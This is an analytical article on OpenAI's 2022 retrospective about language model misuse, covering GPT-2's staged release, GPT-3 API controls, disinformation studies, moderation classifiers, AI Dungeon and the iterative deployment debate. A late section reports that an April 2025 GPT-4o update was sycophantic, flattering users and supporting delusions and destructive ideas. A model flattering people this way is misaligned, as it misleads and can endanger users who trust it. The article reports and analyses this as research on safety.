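# OpenAI's 2022 retrospective on language model safety and misuse

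## What OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and GPT-3

In "Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse", a post published on 3 March 2022 by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, Miles Brundage and seven colleagues described how people had misused the company's language model GPT-3. They reported that the misuse often differed from the political disinformation OpenAI had feared most.

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. Given an opening, called a prompt, it continues the text in a fitting style. What it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts they choose, and its maker cannot take it back. With an API (application programming interface), the weights stay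 on the provider's computers. Outsiders send in prompts and get text in return, and the provider can watch what they do and cut them off. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 and put GPT-3 behind an API. Worry about misuse, meaning the intentional use of a system to cause harm or break its provider's rules, shaped both decisions.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical ones. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses OpenAI could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts,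 and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the training data, and released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters.

OpenAI based its fears on what the model could write and cited no case of anyone misusing a language model. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to give the field time to talk before many did.

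In May 2019 OpenAI published the next version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, and called its policy "staged release". Under this policy, a developer publishes a family of models in steps, usually smaller ones first, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI judged the new version riskier than the first but thought many others could already train something similar. It shared the two larger versions privately with outside researchers.

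The third version, with 774 million parameters, came out in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. The full model followed in November.

OpenAI published a report on the experiment in August and revised it in November. The company had found minimal evidence of misuse. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

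The absence of misuse was weaker evidence than it looked, because nobody outside a few partner institutions had the full model during those nine months, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Still, OpenAI wrote in a later comment to a US government agency that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

### Would readers believe it?

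Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain tested the fear that GPT-2 could produce convincing fake news. They imagined a propagandist who writes the false opening of a story and uses the model to generate the rest. They gave the publicly available GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations, and kept the three most convincing. About 500 people read either one of these versions or the real article. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 58% to 72% for the generated versions. Roughly a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said they would share the least credible generated version. Kreps and McCain published the results in Foreign Affairs, in an article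 available from Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*.

These results depended a good deal on human selection, as the researchers screened outputs for errors of grammar, fact and coherence. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the academic paper that grew out of the project, reproduces one discarded output, a story about North Korea that switches to Easter cake and chocolate chip pancakes. Even after screening, one of the three texts the researchers used identified Congressman Ted Lieu as the chairman of a committee that does not exist. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could spot such dubious details and still take the story for authentic.

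Further rounds tested the two larger models. OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion version. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that people were largely unable to tell the model's text from a journalist's, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage, later the lead author of the 2022 post, worked at OpenAI, which had given the Cornell researchers early access to the model. Kreps and McCain were not very reassured by the finding. In their Brookings article, they pointed out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, had been trying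 to harden existing opinions rather than change them. They added that a propagandist can also benefit from making so much noise that citizens stop listening.

### Precaution or publicity

Some AI researchers called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a smart precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

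Hugh Zhang made the fullest case against withholding GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons, he argued, because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout. But a forged photograph loses most of its power once everyone knows how easy forgery is, so the best defence against deceptive technology is to make it as public as possible. Zhang also thought the fear was premature. OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next, and OpenAI had picked it by hand. The hand-picking became a weaker objection when Zhang corrected his article, because he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples and the right ones were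 much closer in quality to the chosen ones. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date.

Eric Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, answered that the Photoshop comparison fails because people mostly inform one another in words, with pictures as support. People can learn to distrust photographs, but getting by while distrusting all writing is much harder. Zelikman was less worried about fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments to the US communications regulator on net neutrality had been detectable because they repeated nearly the same wording. A model like GPT-2 could avoid that repetition by writing any number of short, varied comments. He conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could build such a model themselves, and he expected a public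 copy within months.

The facts supported the critics on that last point. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the model was too easy to copy for staged release to do much good, though she thought the precedent might be useful later. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)*, published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release without claiming to settle the question.

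OpenAI could defend the staged release of GPT-2 even if the model was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, its policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment". The release makes more sense as a rehearsal than as a barrier to misuse, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution. But a rehearsal is hard to reconcile with headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had adopted a staged release for a similar model, applauded the gradual approach but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare".

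### GPT-3 and the move to an API

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its developers described possible misuse more systematically than OpenAI had in its 2019 announcement of GPT-2. They listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win a victim's trust. Each of these required people who could write well enough, and a good language model might remove that need.

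OpenAI also looked at who might misuse the models. To track people with low or moderate skill, it monitored forums where users discussed misinformation, malware and fraud. Discussion of misusing language models rose with the press coverage of GPT-2 in spring 2019, but OpenAI had since found less experimentation and no successful misuse. To assess well-funded groups, such as those working for states, it consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2 came out. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a serious investment, because nobody had shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text and because their content was still hard to control.

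Unreliable output was a further obstacle. A propaganda bot that writes coherent text 99% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time still needs a person to check its output, which limits how far an operation can grow. GPT-3's developers concluded that the threat from less skilled users was not immediate, but that models would eventually become reliable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors.

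In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 through its first API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The largest models were so expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. Only the third reason is about safety. The API addressed the main weakness of the GPT-2 release, which was that OpenAI had no control over the model after the delayed publication.

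The early controls were strict:

- OpenAI ran the API as a private beta, and developers had to join a waitlist.
- Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.
- Rate limits restricted how many requests a user could send in a given time.
- Caps on the length of inputs and outputs made it harder to produce text in bulk, though the 2022 post would report that they did little against misuse.
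- OpenAI cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception or astroturfing.

The reviewers focused most on how open-ended an application was. OpenAI worried far more about a tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt than about one that kept to a single topic or had a person check the results.

### Georgetown's test of GPT-3

OpenAI also gave outside researchers free access, including a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who spent about half a year trying to produce disinformation with GPT-3. They published the results in May 2021 as CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation*. They had set the model six tasks that real campaigns involve:

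| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Did well; fine-tuning made results consistent |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Did reasonably well in a small trial |
| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives in the manner of QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on believers unknown |
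| Wedging | Messages aimed at racial, religious or other groups to divide them | Credible within minutes when a human helped |
| Persuasion | Messages to change minds on two foreign policy issues | Shifted survey answers when humans chose the messages |

The persuasion result drew the most attention. After people read five short messages against sanctions on China, which GPT-3 wrote and the researchers selected, the share opposed doubled. Kreps and her colleagues had found that GPT-2's news stories barely changed readers' opinions, but the two experiments are hard to compare because the Georgetown messages were arguments against sanctions, while the Cornell texts were imitation news reports.

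GPT-3 was weaker at writing articles and essays than at writing comments and short social media posts. When the Georgetown team gave it headlines and asked for stories in the style of particular newspapers, the team's own classifier classified only 52% of its New York Times imitations as matching the paper's style. Fine-tuning helped a lot, though the team fine-tuned the older GPT-2 rather than GPT-3. Drew Lohn, one of the researchers, said in an interview republished by CSET that he was unsure how many disinformation actors would want long pieces.

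The team concluded that no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, a line that Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted on the day of publication. But a skilled operator with GPT-3, they wrote, could produce passable messages on a much larger scale than before. CSET considered its results a low estimate of what a determined government could do, and advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread messages instead of trying to work out who or what had written them.

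Some coverage went further. Wired's headline announced that GPT-3 could now write disinformation "and dupe human readers". The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that GPT-3 could not do this on its own, because people had to sift its output, and that troll farms already had cheaper ways to find lies that work. The Georgetown team would have agreed about the sifting, and the point about cost resembles what the threat analysts had told OpenAI a year earlier. But The Next Web overstated its case when it called GPT-3's articles "pretty much useless" for deceiving people, since the Georgetown team had rated GPT-3's medium-length stories good. Neither side could point to a real campaign, and whether anyone would bother to use GPT-3 this way was still a guess. The Georgetown team had measured only what it could write and,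 in one survey, how readers responded.

In November 2021, OpenAI abolished the waitlist and stopped manually vetting developers before they could try the model. It credited better safeguards, such as stricter content filters, for the change. Its rules still prohibited projects that knowingly generated political content, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. IT Pro asked the company how it would police the larger number of users but got no reply before publication.

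## What the 2022 post reported, and what it left out

Less than four months after ending the waitlist, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), an account of what it had learned from running the API since June 2020. Miles Brundage wrote it with Katie Mayer, Tyna Eloundou, Sandhini Agarwal, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Jan Leike and Pamela Mishkin. They hoped to help other AI developers, and argued that releasing powerful models to real users had taught OpenAI far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

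The 2022 post reported three lessons. People often misused GPT-3 in ways other than those OpenAI had feared most. Existing tests of language models missed many of the problems that came up in practice. And basic safety research made the models more useful to customers.

### Expected and observed misuse

OpenAI had designed its customer rules and detection systems around the dangers research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. By March 2022 it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Brundage and his colleagues gave two examples: spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

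OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of this misuse, and that it had anticipated some but had not expected so much of it. The post did not say which examples were which, but OpenAI had clearly foreseen spam, which it had prohibited since the API opened. Racist role-play is more likely to have been a surprise. The 2020 rules mentioned harassment and radicalisation, but a user who acts out a racist fantasy with a model may not be harassing or recruiting anyone.

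The medical spam OpenAI found is a good argument for learning from deployment. If OpenAI had only studied GPT-3 in the laboratory, it would have kept preparing for propaganda and malware, with little reason to look for spam of this kind. The API let it start with a small group of users, try out risky applications with a few customers, watch how people used the model and review incidents afterwards. Brundage and his colleagues believed that this had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off approach, though they gave no figures for the comparison. They did not dismiss the earlier concern about propaganda, and OpenAI had recently helped to organise a workshop on influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

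OpenAI admitted that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product, and had filtered toxic text out of the model's training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had taken longer to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy covering it.

Brundage and his colleagues cited InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as evidence that safety research has commercial value. OpenAI had developed it to make progress on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. Brundage and his colleagues did not expect safety and profit to coincide every time. They noted that more powerful systems may take longer to evaluate, and that fully automated copywriting could benefit the customer while making public information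 worse. They thought current models' effects on jobs might already be significant and would grow, but they did not understand the net effect well.

OpenAI presented these lessons as experience from one kind of deployment and did not suggest that everyone should follow its approach. It wrote that the lessons applied mainly to companies offering models through an API, though it expected some of the discussion to help people building their own applications or considering an open-source release.

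### The cap on output length

OpenAI most clearly changed its mind about long-form content, meaning articles and essays. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading pieces by hand. OpenAI saw long text from a model as a similar threat, so it capped the length of what customers could generate. It later ran a pilot with a few customers to learn when it could safely allow longer output, and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short-form content, such as comments and replies, "could be the greater risk" when it amplifies misleading material or gets more people to engage with it.

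The pilot is better evidence against the caps than for the danger of short-form content. If customers break the rules about as often with a cap as without one, the cap is a poor safeguard. But fake articles could still do more harm than fake comments. Brundage and his colleagues did not report how many customers took part, how long the pilot ran or which violations they counted. The handful of customers working with OpenAI on the trial probably did not include propagandists, who might have made more use of the extra length.

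In the Georgetown experiments, GPT-3 did best at writing varied short messages. This gave some independent support to the worry about short-form content, though the experiments tested only what the model could write.

OpenAI was already loosening its rules when the post came out. Its guidelines had generally ruled out tools that wrote a paragraph or more of open-ended text. On 19 January 2022, six weeks before the post, OpenAI simplified its rules on copywriting and article writing, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. The log doesn't include a reason, but the change fits what OpenAI had learned from the pilot.

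### Benchmarks and the moderation tool

Brundage and his colleagues found that academic benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, often failed to reflect the risks they saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others lumped every problem together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which cannot show what a model writes when it generates text freely. Others left out kinds of output that OpenAI had found correlated with misuse, such as erotic content.

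OpenAI had been building its own evaluations and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and promised to release new evaluation tools soon. One result was the Moderation endpoint, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced that August in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). Developers submit text, and the tool assesses whether it is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. OpenAI made it free for checking text generated through its API and published a test dataset with it. The company later extended the tool to images, as it explained in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, and still offered it in late 2026.

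The accompanying paper supports the complaint about academic data. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one set of classifiers on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 artificial ones. They trained another set on the same material plus 60,000 examples from real API traffic. They tested both sets on real traffic, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds undesired text without raising false alarms.

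| Category | Share of randomly sampled traffic | Score without real traffic in training | Score with real traffic in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Real traffic improved the classifiers in every category, and without it they were almost useless at finding self-harm. Markov and colleagues thought the public data differed too much from what API users wrote. Public examples are usually short and often come from Wikipedia or Twitter, while API prompts are much longer and contain sample answers for the model to imitate.

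The paper also gave rates, which the post had not. About 3.4% of randomly sampled traffic fell into at least one undesired category. This figure counts undesired text regardless of the user's intent, so it does not measure misuse directly. The tool had no category for disinformation, spam, fraud or malware, although OpenAI's rules banned them all. Part of the difficulty is that a fake grassroots comment may read exactly like a sincere one, whereas a classifier can recognise erotic writing from the text alone. OpenAI could therefore learn little from the new classifiers about how common propaganda was.

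Classifiers like these depend on people who read and label toxic text. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that protecting these workers' mental health was "an industry-wide challenge", but did not describe its own arrangements. Drawing on a Time investigation, Quartz's *OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT* later reported that the contractor Sama paid workers in Kenya $1.32 to $2 an hour from November 2021 to February 2022. It also reported that the work had traumatised them.

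### Detected misuse and actual misuse

The post's first lesson is based on the "hundreds of actors", a number that is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not define an actor, break the number down by type of misuse, show how it had changed over time or compare it with the number of users. OpenAI (2021) had reported "tens of thousands of developers" on its platform in November 2021. The misuse rate would be very roughly one in a hundred if each actor was one developer, but far lower if actors included the people who used the developers' products.

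A bigger problem is that OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. Suppose 100 spammers and 100 propagandists use the API, and OpenAI catches 90% of the spammers but only 10% of the propagandists. It will ban 90 spammers and 10 propagandists, so spam will look nine times as common as propaganda even though the two are equally common. The ratio among banned users is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection rates, and outsiders knew neither factor.

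The detection rates probably differed. Spammers send messages in bulk, which is easy to notice, while a propagandist who asks for a few dozen varied comments looks much like a copywriter. The API's early controls may also have discouraged some propagandists from applying, so even an accurate count would not have shown how many people wanted to use GPT-3 for propaganda.

OpenAI had designed its detection with political content and malware in mind, but it still found many other kinds of misuse, so its choice of where to look cannot easily explain the variety it reported. The post is good evidence that misuse was broader than OpenAI had expected, but weak evidence that influence operations were rare, which Brundage and his colleagues did not claim. They closed by asking what kinds of incidents they might "still be failing to detect and anticipate".

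### The AI Dungeon crisis

The post does not mention AI Dungeon, a text role-playing game in which OpenAI had missed a serious problem for months. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game with GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but not Latitude.

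OpenAI told WIRED that in April 2021 a new monitoring system found some players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude, however, says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of players publishing such stories and started the conversation with OpenAI. Players had been pointing out online since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. GPT-3 had been running in the game for about nine months before OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem.

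Latitude rushed out a filter, which angered players by flagging phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Players also objected to staff reading their private stories. In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, some said they used explicit scenarios as a kind of therapy, including one who was working through childhood sexual assault.

The system, rather than the players, was at fault for some of the prohibited content. Members of the game's community found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. The game could produce banned scenes that nobody had asked for, and Latitude banned some players for text they had not written. It would be wrong to call those cases misuse.

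Steven Adler, one of the post's eight authors, led OpenAI's product safety team at the time. He described the crisis in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that the game's stories quickly turned into sexual fantasies, sometimes initiated by the user and sometimes by the AI, and that some involved children or violent abductions. One analysis had found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd".

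That figure probably came from outside OpenAI, because it closely matches one that a security researcher published in April 2021. After finding a flaw that exposed players' private stories, the researcher downloaded those created over four days and searched the players' input in 188,000 of them for sexual words. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) put the share with "explicitly lewd" input at 31.4% and called this a lower bound because the word list was incomplete. But a single match marked a whole story, and the stories averaged about 20 player inputs, so the share of explicit text may have been much smaller. The figure also includes fiction about consenting adults, with no separate count of scenes involving children.

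After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler said this was because users were forming intense emotional attachments to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and OpenAI lacked the tools to manage this safely. When OpenAI announced a ban on adult content in November 2021, it gave the narrower reason that its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. By then it had made a separate arrangement with Latitude. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, requests that triggered OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own models instead from August. Explicit output from OpenAI's models could then fall even if players kept writing the same stories.

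The AI Dungeon crisis would have been a strong example for the post, since it was a large problem that became apparent only through deployment. It would also have shown the drawback of learning that way, because OpenAI had exempted a popular customer from its filters and then taken months to notice what was happening. Brundage and his colleagues said that erotic content was correlated with misuse, and they admitted to poorly filtered training data and slow responses. These points fit the episode well, but only readers who already knew about AI Dungeon could have made the connection.

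### What the post expected

The post contains few forecasts, but later evidence can test several of its claims about misuse:

- Short-form content that amplifies misleading material could be a greater risk than long-form content (stated, as a possibility).
- Caps on output length will do little to prevent misuse (implied by the pilot).
- Misuse will range well beyond influence operations and include a good deal of ordinary abuse such as spam (implied by the cases OpenAI had seen).
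- Influence operations will remain a risk that providers need to address (implied by OpenAI's continued work on them).
- Providers will keep running into kinds of misuse that they did not anticipate (implied by the closing question).
- A provider that monitors its API can reduce misuse more than one that takes a hands-off approach (stated about OpenAI's first two years, implied for later ones).

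## How the post was received and where its lessons are disputed

The post drew little public comment by name. Jeremy Kahn had covered InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced five weeks before the post, for Fortune in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). The post's lessons on misuse seem to have had no such coverage, and scholars have rarely cited the post by title. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a paper on design flaws in software built around language models, includes the post in a long list of web pages, next to forum threads about API bans.

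OpenAI thanked Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, among others, for feedback on the post and related work. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected to each developer setting its own release policy. They argued that a single developer could do serious harm by releasing something unsafe, and that when companies keep their experience to themselves, others are left to rediscover the same harms. They proposed a board of developers and outsiders to review researchers' requests for access to models. The developer would keep the final decision, but everyone could see when it went against the board's advice.

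The Stanford essay dealt with access for researchers rather than customers, and it did not mention the post. But Liang and colleagues wanted a shared process for choosing among different paths, whereas Brundage and his colleagues had written in the post that it could be valuable for different developers to take different ones.

### The joint best practices

The nearest thing to a follow-up was a joint statement that OpenAI published on 2 June 2022 with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other sellers of language models. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers prohibit misuse such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforce the ban through measures such as rate limits, content filters and monitoring. It also recommends that they test their models thoroughly and document known weaknesses. One recommendation closely resembles the post's title: "Publicly disclose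 lessons learned regarding LLM safety and misuse". Another is to give people who review model outputs decent working conditions, including the right to opt out of a task.

The statement grew out of exchanges among the three companies, not directly out of the post. Brundage described these exchanges in an interview for SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022). In the autumn of 2021, staff from the companies attended a workshop on disinformation, where they compared the misuse they were seeing. They had also been reading one another's rules to check, for instance, whether they defined hate speech in the same way. Brundage hoped the statement would save new companies from having to start from nothing and give customers and the public a standard for judging providers.

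Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the statement, as did a director at Georgetown's CSET. Liang praised it as a first step but added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The three companies that issued the statement had written its principles themselves. The principles included no deadline for disclosure and did not specify what a provider had to disclose, so a company could satisfy the disclosure recommendation with a post like OpenAI's, which contained almost no figures.

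### Whether deployment teaches what research cannot

In the same interview, Brundage defended the post's main claim, that OpenAI had learned far more by releasing its models than it could have from research alone. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which at first let users upload and alter pictures of themselves. OpenAI later stopped allowing this because it decided the feature was one of the riskier ones, since someone could upload a picture of another person and show them in a bad situation. Brundage said such judgements are hard to make before you see how people use a system. This example is not very persuasive, because anyone familiar with photo-editing software could have foreseen the problem.

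Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demonstration, then withdrew the demonstration within three days after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, cited the episode in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) as a case of large-scale probing revealing flaws. But she also saw a limit to what a developer can learn this way. Some harms may not be detectable before release, and afterwards they may be difficult to trace to a particular system. A provider can see what a customer generates but often can't see how the customer uses it.

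In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made the broader claim that the company released systems one after another partly to "enrich our understanding of safety and misuse", almost the same words as in the 2022 post. OpenAI called this policy iterative deployment, meaning that it releases successive systems to users and uses what it learns to make the next ones safer.

OpenAI now based the policy on an expectation that AI would develop through a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which would teach it how to make the next one safe. If so, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. A developer who expects a leap can prepare only by practising on today's weaker systems, treating them with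 "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2.

The 2022 post claimed only that deployment was informative. Evidence for that claim does not establish the later one, because a company can learn a great deal from releasing a model and still cause more harm than the new knowledge prevents.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected to its account of GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his reply on X. Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

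The record supports Brundage on OpenAI's motives. A model far short of AGI would have been enough to attempt any of the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019, and even the 2025 statement gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding GPT-2. But his phrase "100% consistent" is too strong. OpenAI learned about GPT-2 mainly from its partners' research and from online forums, whereas with GPT-3 it could watch customers use the model. Solaiman treats staged release and API access as separate methods for similar reasons.

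Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Evidence of harm often comes from releasing a model, so if OpenAI requires proof before it holds a model back, it will often get that proof too late to prevent the harm.

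Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar argument about GPT-2 in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, when nobody knew what would happen. Not much did, but Mowshowitz argued that the fears look silly only in hindsight. He supported iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, and thought a company could move faster when it kept control of the model and could switch it off. But he said the company must also use deployment to work out when to stop.

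Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that the lessons would carry over from one model to the next. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from the old ones. OpenAI had partly conceded this in its statement, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

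Chaudhry's charge fits some releases better than others. The 2022 post described private betas, small pilots and reviews before wider access, and Brundage told SuperDataScience that the point was to avoid "going from zero to a million users overnight". OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it might test riskier models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. But it did not say what evidence would lead it to do so, and so did not resolve Brundage's worry about the burden of proof.

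### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, seven weeks after Brundage's criticism, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the result gave both sides some evidence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. The post's claim covered safety as well as misuse, so this case is relevant even though the users intended no harm and were not misusing the model.

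Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version while others keep the old one. In an explanation that software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said the results of both had generally looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over these testers' judgement.

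Steven Adler, Brundage's co-author on the post, blamed a missing test in an essay that DT Next republished in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had admitted it did not test for sycophancy, though researchers had known about the risk for years. The test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

Releasing the update quickly exposed the fault, but OpenAI could have found it in the laboratory without putting users at risk, so the case does little to support the claim that deployment reveals what research cannot. The A/B tests are a bigger problem for OpenAI's argument. They were a small, careful deployment of the kind the 2022 post had recommended, and they favored the faulty update because people tend to like a model that flatters them. What a company learns from deployment depends on what it measures. The argument for deployment is much stronger for dangers nobody anticipated, which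 may include some of the misuse of GPT-3.

### Incident statistics

A provider that offers its model only through an API can see misuse that nobody else can. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that it could not have disrupted certain hackers if it had published the weights of its best models. API-only access also makes outsiders depend on the provider for information about misuse.

In the 2022 post, OpenAI said it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year" to make discussions of misuse more concrete. This expressed interest but was not a firm promise, and OpenAI does not appear to have published such statistics in 2022. Its moderation paper that August came closest, but it measured undesired text rather than misuse and did not show what action OpenAI had taken.

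A year after the post, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that there seemed to be no documented malicious use of language models outside research, despite years of warnings. They had found many cases of people using the models to cheat or make easy money, but without meaning to hurt anyone. OpenAI had already reported stopping "hundreds of actors", but it had published no cases that others could examine. When a colleague asked whether malicious uses might just be harder to detect, Narayanan and Kapoor thought this implausible, because software that recognises machine-written text works fairly well on large collections even when it often misjudges single items. However, identifying text as machine-written doesn't show that anyone used it to deceive.

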